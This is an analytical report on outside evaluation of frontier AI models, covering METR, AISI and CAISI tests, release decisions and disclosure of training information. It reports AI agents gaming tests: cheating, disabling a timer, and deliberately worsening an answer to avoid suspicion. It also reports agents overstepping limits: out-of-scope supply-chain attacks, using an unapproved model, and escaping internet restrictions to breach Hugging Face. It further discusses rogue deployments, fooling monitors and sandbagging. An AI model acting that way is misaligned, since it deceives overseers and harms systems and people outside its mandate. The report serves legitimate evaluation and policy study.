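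Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and the choice changed the result enormously:

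| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first method probably underrates a model that could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The last method counts finding a loophole as doing the work, and its result is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so Sol must have cheated on every attempt at them. METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement.

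METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This seems reasonable, but METR based it on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and its own test contributed little. An evaluator who relies on the trend would also be slow to notice a model that had jumped ahead of it. The discovery of the cheating was more valuable, because an evaluator who looked only at scores could have mistaken the cheating for skill.

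More days might have let METR repair the tasks and run them again, but the underlying difficulty would have remained, because the next model may find different loopholes. METR also thinks that its instructions and the software around a model can affect how often the model cheats. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

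### Claude Opus 5.5

METR tested Opus 5.5 through an interface over 10 business days to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The five tasks included a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

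In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination." Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external testers. METR said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

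The five tasks provide better evidence for the first claim than for the second. Someone who queries a model can learn what it does well, but finding out whether a company's research sped up last spring requires the company's records. METR later published an assessment based on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The later estimate included newer, unreleased models, so it doesn't show that the September result was wrong.

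### GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise. The testing took place entirely in a simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity turned off. The institute published its results on 28 September.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this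 as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's tests had ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order to the institute's test. OpenAI wrote in its system card that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The security company Socket writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

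Both results could be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges, while Sol solved 34, and a more skilled model will complete more of the attacks it starts. But skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the institute found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

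In the institute's view, the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. The institute still thought it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents. The test is strong evidence that OpenAI's 0% does not hold in all settings, but much weaker evidence about how often a customer's copy of Astra, with its filters on, would do something similar.

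### The company's review of the report

Companies usually read an evaluator's report before the public does, and may have the right to change it. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI was reviewing the Sol report for confidential information, not approving its conclusions about risk. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

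Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions made to its GPT-5 report in such a review included details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

A company has good reason to check that an evaluator's report doesn't reveal its secrets. But readers have to take the evaluator's word that the company removed nothing else. If the company could remove only confidential material, and the report had a note wherever something was missing, the secrets would be just as well protected.

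Companies can also leave a finding out of their own publicity. When OpenAI launched Astra, it described the simulated attacks in the system card but not in the announcement, as Socket pointed out. The institute published a fuller account 25 days after the rollout began.

### Whether findings have changed a release

There is little public evidence that outside testing has changed a developer's decision to release a model. The closest case involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot, found high rates of deception, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic released a later version in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. But its own staff had noticed similar behaviour, so Apollo's advice may not have been decisive.

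OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes another case, in which CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system, but it red-teamed the released version, so its findings came too late to affect the launch. OpenAI says its work with the two institutes led to real improvements in security.

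OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It wanted stronger protections after tests revealed concerning autonomous behaviour, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026). Reuters described the tests as internal, so the case is evidence that a company's own testing can delay a launch, but not that outside evaluation can.

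OpenAI had the outside findings on GPT-6 Astra in time to print them in the system card, and it still released the model. That may have been defensible, since its standard safeguards should block the behaviour. OpenAI released the later GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version the UK institute had tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Nothing suggests that OpenAI tightened the safeguards because of the institute's results.

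The public record could understate the influence of outsiders. Confidentiality agreements may hide fixes that companies made, and a developer may be more careful because it knows that someone else will look. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used." Evaluators have also rarely said in public that a model was too dangerous to release, so companies have had few such warnings to follow or ignore. But the main argument for testing at this stage is that it could stop a launch, and that advantage remains largely theoretical. Even if testing did stop a launch, the company may already have been using the model internally for some time.

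Results from outside testers have had a more visible effect on people who defend computer networks. After the UK institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the institute's simulated company network in every completed run, the country's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The institute had tested a pre-release version, but its warning became public about two weeks after the model's release.

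## Testing a model after its release

Once a model is on sale, an evaluator needs only an account to test it. The company doesn't set the deadline and has no right to read the report first. The evaluator also tests the system that customers use, including its filters and standing instructions. A checkpoint supplied before release may differ from that system.

After a model is released, many groups can test it at once. Suppose any one team has a 2% chance of finding an obscure weakness. If 100 teams look independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The chance would be lower if the teams all tried the same tricks. Groups can also repeat each other's tests, which is rarely possible before release, when only a few evaluators have access.

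Repeating a test is easiest with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because two teams can be sure they have the same model. The company behind a closed model can change the system without changing its name. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release in June 2026. A filter passed the question to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered it normally. A result for a closed model is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the test.

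### Testing without the developer

METR's three evaluations without the developers' involvement covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) tested a copy of R1, a reasoning model, on another company's servers. The 76 tasks were mostly in hacking, AI research, software engineering and self-replication. R1's time horizon was about 35 minutes, slightly longer than the 33 minutes of DeepSeek's earlier model V3. On six AI research tasks, with 16 hours for each, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. METR concluded that R1 was roughly level with the leading models of September 2024 and probably couldn't speed up AI progress much.

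METR had made the tasks easier than the real-world activities they represent, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability. But that inference depends on how well METR elicited the model's abilities, and METR called its elicitation moderate. Less than a week's work on the software around R1 had noticeably improved its performance on practice tasks, and METR expected further training for this kind of work to improve it again. Anyone could download the weights and do that training, so METR's figures are not an upper limit on what a determined user could get from R1.

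METR also didn't try to rule out sandbagging by R1, and it warned that its tests were not robust to it. Later that year, it could say more about GPT-5 because OpenAI helped. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR could read R1's reasoning too, so it could have done a similar review without DeepSeek's help. But it had no substitute for the checklist answers, because only people inside a company can say how they trained a model.

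Outsiders can sometimes answer a narrow question about training on their own. METR confirmed that DeepSeek-V3's high score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was not due to its having seen the questions in training. In June 2025 METR published preliminary test results for more DeepSeek and Qwen models, and judged the latest DeepSeek models to be about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024.

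In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, ran an open-weight model itself (CAISI, 2026). It put DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of them not public, it was about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, which reduces the concern that a US agency might have reasons to find a Chinese model wanting. The comparison is good evidence that outsiders can correct a developer's claims without the developer's help.

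### When a finding comes too late

When a model is tested after its release, people are already using it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. People had been able to get that help for three weeks by the time the assessment was finished.

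Z.ai could not have recalled the model either. People who download open weights can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them privately. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Developers sometimes leave a short gap before publishing a model's weights, when a warning could still change what they do. In July 2026 the UK institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploits and offensive hacking without refusing. Moonshot was due to publish the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). Until then Moonshot could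 have held the weights back and added safeguards, though safeguards on open weights are easy to remove.

Developers can withdraw a closed model, but the public sees less of it than of an open-weight one. Developers often hide the raw chain of thought from customers, so when a closed model scores poorly, an outside tester can't check its reasoning for signs of sandbagging. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read its reasoning, inspect its activations and retrain it, which is deeper access than most evaluators get to a closed model before release.

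Terms of service are another obstacle to testing closed models. Adversarial testing means trying to make a model do what its developer forbids, and to the developer it can look exactly like an attack. The developer may block the requests or close the account, so researchers who depend on that account for other work have a good reason to avoid adversarial testing.

### What a finding can still change

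A finding after release can lead a company to repair or tighten a safeguard, withdraw the model, or build the next one differently. Most of these happened with Fable 5 within a month.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of why it suspended two of its models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which was for a small group of trusted partners and had the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models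 for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. No outside test before a release has had such a visible effect.

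However, the response may have been out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor, but anyone with Amazon's prompts can easily check the claim. The repair also inconvenienced users, because the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often.

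Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing safeguards) is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily others could discover the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would also help evaluators, because a government or company could respond to a minor finding without taking a whole model offline.

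The episode also led Anthropic to promise designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance national security capabilities, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic said its technical staff would work alongside the testers.

When testing reveals a problem in an open-weight model after its release, the people who defend computer networks are often best placed to act on it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute describes this gap as time for defenders to act before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

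### The dispute over Fable 5's research filters

Fable 5 had caused a different argument in the three days before its withdrawal. According to a paragraph in its 319-page system card, Anthropic would make the model less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as help with building the systems that train large language models or with designing AI chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes the paragraph. Anthropic might, for instance, alter the prompt or steer the model's activations. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would not tell the user that the answers were worse. The filters for biology and hacking, by contrast, openly switched the user to a weaker model.

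Researchers objected within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Critics also feared that academics would not be able to benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI.

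The secrecy was worse for evaluators than the restriction, because testers can see a refusal and report it or leave it out, while a weakened answer looks like the best the model can do. An evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have unknowingly published a figure that was too low. The company's weakening of the answers would have had the same effect as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

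Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing them through the model "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." Doing this covertly has some logic, since people who can see that they have hit a filter can rephrase the request until it gets through. But the same is true of the biology and hacking filters, which Anthropic had made visible from the start.

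The day after the release, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and agreed to make the limits visible. Fable 5 would now openly pass flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The restriction stayed, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Some outside safety researchers later found that the filters blocked questions about training even very small experimental models, while others did similar work without trouble.

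Anthropic has since loosened a different filter, the one on biology questions. At launch, Fable 5 was blocked from answering almost all of them because Anthropic thought that misuse could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In August, Anthropic cut those blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). This didn't help people studying AI. Making the AI research filter visible had solved the problem of misleading results, but a safety researcher with an ordinary account still couldn't find out what Fable 5 could do without that filter.

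### Privileged access and legal protection

A company can give some testers more than the public gets, even after release:

| Access after release | What the tester can use | Who can get it | Main drawback for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The product, with its filters | Almost anyone who accepts the terms | A refusal may hide an ability, and adversarial tests may cost the tester the account |
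| Downloaded weights | The whole model, including its reasoning and activations | Anyone with enough computing power, if the developer publishes the weights | The developer may explain little about training |
| Reporting programme | The product, plus a channel for reporting flaws | Security researchers | The filters stay on |
| Restricted version, such as Mythos 5 | A model with fewer safeguards | Approved partners | The company may choose partners for reasons unrelated to evaluation |
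| Safeguards-off version for evaluators | The model without refusals or filters | Evaluators the company selects | The company can refuse |

Restricted versions do little for evaluation, as Mythos 5 illustrates. Anthropic chose its partners for the model to defend important software, so an AI safety group would not necessarily qualify, even with excellent security. Access also came to depend on the US government, which approved the model's return to a set of American organisations on 26 June.

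Testing a version of Fable 5 without safeguards would have answered the question that could not be resolved with its filters on. Companies already give some evaluators such versions before release, and they have fewer reasons to refuse afterwards. The model is no longer a commercial secret, and with no launch to delay, an evaluator could spend months on it instead of days. The main remaining objection is the security risk of an unfiltered model, which also existed before release.

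Reporting programmes are easier to offer. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened one on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies, and invited researchers to submit hacking-related jailbreaks. It did not say in the announcement whether it would protect them from legal action or from losing their accounts.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith, normally on condition that they report flaws privately and don't use or spread anything dangerous they obtain. One argument for it is that the threat of a ban can deter more honest testers than attackers, which makes an attacker more likely to find a flaw first. Suppose 90 honest testers and 10 attackers, all equally skilled, are looking for the same flaw. The chance that an attacker finds it first is 10%. If the threat of a ban scares off 80 of the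 honest testers and none of the attackers, the chance rises to 50%.

Attackers could claim to be testing in good faith, so a company would still need to investigate suspicious accounts, and it might reasonably ask testers to register first. A safe harbour also leaves the filters on, so it helps people who test safeguards much more than those who want to measure what the model can do without them. But it requires no new access to the model, and companies that refuse to provide an unfiltered version for security reasons could still offer a safe harbour.

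## Periodic assessment of models used only inside the company

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can harm the public while only its developer has it, much as a dangerous pathogen can while it is still in a laboratory. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and medical devices because crash tests and clinical trials mainly protect the people who use the product. The same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or very wide use.

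Someone could steal the model, or an employee could misuse it without anyone outside knowing it exists. Even during training, the model could also cause harm when it works as an agent, meaning it acts on a computer instead of only answering questions. METR's examples include an agent that sabotages the company's research and one that copies its own weights to computers the company doesn't control.

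Theft is also harder to reverse than the other dangers. A company can withdraw a model to stop customers from misusing it, and end internal use to stop its staff from doing so, but thieves can take the weights for as long as the company stores them. An outside test can't prevent theft at any stage, but the company can learn from an early test how much security the model needs. This is one reason METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR still considers testing before release necessary, because it can prevent harm by customers.

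In January 2025, warnings that a model could harm people outside the company without being released were largely about the future. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a consequence of how little access evaluators had to what happens inside developers.

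### Release dates or calendar dates

Most outside testing still happens around a launch. Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (2025), published by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, accepts that system cards are established but argues that other approaches would be better. One problem is that companies are in a hurry to launch, so they will rush any work that holds up a launch and perhaps do it badly. Their safety researchers will also have to drop more useful work to finish it. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which is what one would expect under such pressure.

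Greenblatt also thinks that most of the risk comes from internal use. If the rules apply only at release, people may come to believe that a model is harmless until then, and the rules would never cover a model that the company doesn't release. For example, they would not have required an assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI was holding it back. Such rules could also encourage a company not to release its best model.

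Greenblatt would prefer something like a quarterly report. Companies might also have to report on an unreleased model if it was more than trivially ahead of their released models and their staff had used it for longer than a set period.

There is a good case for keeping release as the trigger, however, because everyone can see a launch. If a company launches a model without a system card, journalists notice the same day, and a regulator could act without inspecting anything. Internal use often has no clear start. A checkpoint may spread from a few researchers to a team and then to the whole company without outsiders knowing when. A quarterly deadline is as visible as a launch, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company showed evaluators its best model. After a launch, other people can test the model and may find what the evaluators missed. A company can also be made to wait for a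 launch it wants, but a bad quarterly result doesn't delay anything unless someone has agreed in advance that it will.

Greenblatt opposes requiring an assessment when internal use begins, at least for now, although this would seem to address the danger most directly. The rush would be worse, Greenblatt argues, the rules would become complicated, and companies would resist disclosing models they had not announced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that the company has since adopted for models moving from research to internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. These are the company's own reviews, but they create dated decisions that outsiders could check.

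The main weakness of calendar-based assessment is that it relies on evidence about an older model to judge a newer one. This can work if the safeguards are stronger than the assessed model requires. Greenblatt would ideally want them to be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months.

That margin is shrinking. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If assessments took place on 1 July and 1 January, each of the three would have waited at least two months to be examined. Writing and reviewing a report adds to the delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models it had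 on 15 July were low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, and by then all three newer models had finished training.

Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a major change. They accept periodic reviews only as an interim arrangement. They also list unannounced assessments as an option, which would give a company less chance to prepare. Continuous assessment seems to protect better against internal dangers, but it requires evaluators to have standing access to the company. Periodic assessment requires much less access, and four companies have already agreed to it once.

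### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

In late 2025, METR set out to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to combine these assessments into regular public judgements about the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March.

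Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving. Evaluators need this information because the danger from an agent depends on its permissions and on who is monitoring it, so the same model could be fairly safe at one company and dangerous at another.

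METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information could be disclosed, on 19 May METR published a single public report covering all four. The companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence, but it didn't extend to METR's other work. When METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, OpenAI again had to approve the text.

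METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, motive, and opportunity to do so.

### What METR found

METR tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. They did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as finding software vulnerabilities or rewriting an existing program, and could complete projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves.

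*Landmark new METR report* (2026), an account of the findings by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a test of this weakness. A METR researcher wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal Anthropic models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy between about a third and two thirds. The test is therefore good evidence that the models were not experts at this, but they could have had modest skill.

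The evidence about motive came from agents cheating on hard tasks. METR found that they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. 80,000 Hours gives several examples. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough. An agent that was supposed to make a program run faster disabled the timer instead. Another agent got hold of the answer key and deliberately made its answer worse, because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

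Such an agent could have a reason to start a rogue deployment if it needed more computing power to finish a task. In one case, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use a particular AI model, but its account was out of credit, so it searched online for a free model and used that.

The 80% figure is not a typical rate of cheating. Companies report much lower rates in their system cards, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, so it based its finding about motive mostly on what agents had done while trying to complete a task. This makes the finding more convincing but also narrower. It shows that agents would break rules to succeed at a task, but provides little evidence that they had lasting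 aims of their own.

Whether agents had an opportunity depended largely on monitoring. METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning would probably work. It had design information showing that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, and it also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without reasoning. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic found he could disable or fool some of its monitors.

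METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected them to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. 80,000 Hours omitted "plausibly" when it introduced the finding, which makes it sound more certain than METR did.

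### What the limits do to the conclusion

METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, which could distort the results. If two of ten participating companies got alarming results, and companies with such results left half the time while the others always stayed, then on average one of the nine remaining companies would have an alarming result. The rate would fall from 20% to 11%, and readers who didn't know that anyone had left couldn't correct for it. The right to leave also gives companies bargaining power even if they never use it, because an evaluator who pushes too hard over a redaction could lose the company's whole contribution.

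Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed nothing else that was important to those conclusions. But it acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement, and that it did not mention the removal of interesting details that supported its main claims.

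METR needs to stay on good terms with the companies, and this affected what it wrote. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out claims you can't defend is good practice, but an evaluator that didn't depend on the companies might have worked harder to find out whether they were true.

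METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This may be the most harmful omission. METR found that monitoring varied in quality, but customers, regulators and the companies' own staff can't tell from the report which company's is worst. That company therefore faces no more public pressure to improve than the others.

These limits cast more doubt on the reassuring half of the conclusion than on the warning about small rogue deployments. The companies had little reason to exaggerate the danger, so anything they withheld would probably have made the warning stronger. But for three of the four companies, METR had to judge the monitoring without a test from inside like the one at Anthropic. If one of those companies had described its systems too favourably, METR might not have noticed.

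METR tested the agents itself and found them bad at stealth and strategy, so it did have its own evidence for the reassuring half. Models that recognised the tests could have hidden some of their ability, though METR could at least read their reasoning. The conclusion also allows for fairly weak monitoring, because it is about what would happen once a company was actively investigating. On balance, the pilot gave good grounds for believing that no large, durable rogue deployment was feasible in March 2026, but much weaker grounds for believing that this would still be true by the autumn.

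In its report to supporters, METR wrote that the breadth of analysis and depth of access had let it bound the risk without the caveats that previous projects needed. That is fair with regard to access, because METR could test the models in the pilot, whereas its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report had depended almost entirely on documents and answers from the company. But the limits on what METR could publish are also caveats, and they matter more to readers, who can't see the private reports.

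### Whether METR has repeated it

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but does not appear to have published a second report by late November. Its *Featured Research*, which lists its risk assessments, still had only the February–March report in October. A capability update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November covered public models. METR may still be following the plan, since the first report came out nine weeks after the period it covered, and at that pace a second one covering October or November would not be due until the turn of the year.

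METR has meanwhile studied individual companies in more depth, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides new evidence that assessments need to include unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That explanation no longer fits when the newest internal models are included, and the estimated rate of improvement since October 2025 rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

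The terms for disclosing redactions were clearer than in the pilot. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know that a lot is missing, but they still can't check the assessment's reasoning.

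The first assessments under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 will also cover internal use, concentrating on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal deployment, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi, 2026). ITPro reports that METR will carry out two of them, on alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These projects go deeper than the pilot did, but each covers a single company. A repeat of the pilot would examine several companies over the same period, and would be more useful still if METR could publish a comparison of them.

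## Information about how a model was trained

Two models can get the same test score for different reasons, and evaluators often can't tell why a model got its score unless they know how the company trained it. Five kinds of fact are especially useful: how much computing power the company added since its last model, what behaviour it rewarded, whether it trained on the chain of thought, whether test material got into the training data, and what went wrong during training.

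### How training changes the meaning of a result

Developers compare the scale of their models by effective compute, the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. A company that uses three times as much computation and makes its algorithms twice as efficient increases effective compute sixfold.

Evaluators can use this figure to judge whether a score is plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fourfold increase in effective compute has usually doubled the time horizon of a developer's models. A sixteenfold increase should then roughly quadruple it. If a test finds a gain of only 20%, the evaluators may have elicited the model's capabilities poorly, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. But if effective compute had grown by only 40%, a 20% gain would be about as expected.

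Information about what a company rewarded in training matters most for tests of honesty. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Someone who saw only the second figure would probably conclude that the model was honest. However, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training also made the model more explicit about suspecting a test, and o3 behaves better when it suspects one. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

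The order of training matters too. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model safety training and then trained it further for performance alone, and its covert actions increased again. Evaluators who tested an early checkpoint would therefore want to know what training came after it.

Evaluators who read a model's reasoning need to know whether the company ever penalised the model for what it wrote there. If a sandbagging model mentions its plan in half of its attempts, the chance that ten independent attempts all look innocent is about 0.1%. If training has reduced the mentions to one attempt in 20, the chance is about 60%, and the evaluators would learn very little from the same ten innocent-looking transcripts.

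If test questions leaked into the training data, the model may reproduce memorised answers. This makes the results of a dangerous-capability test look more alarming than they should, but it can make the results of a behaviour test look more reassuring, because the model may recognise the situation and respond as the testers want. Training on similar tasks isn't always a problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it counted the model's score on a public set of coding problems as evidence against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), while noting that OpenAI had probably trained the model on very similar tasks. Training that directly rewards an ability presumably makes that ability harder to hide.

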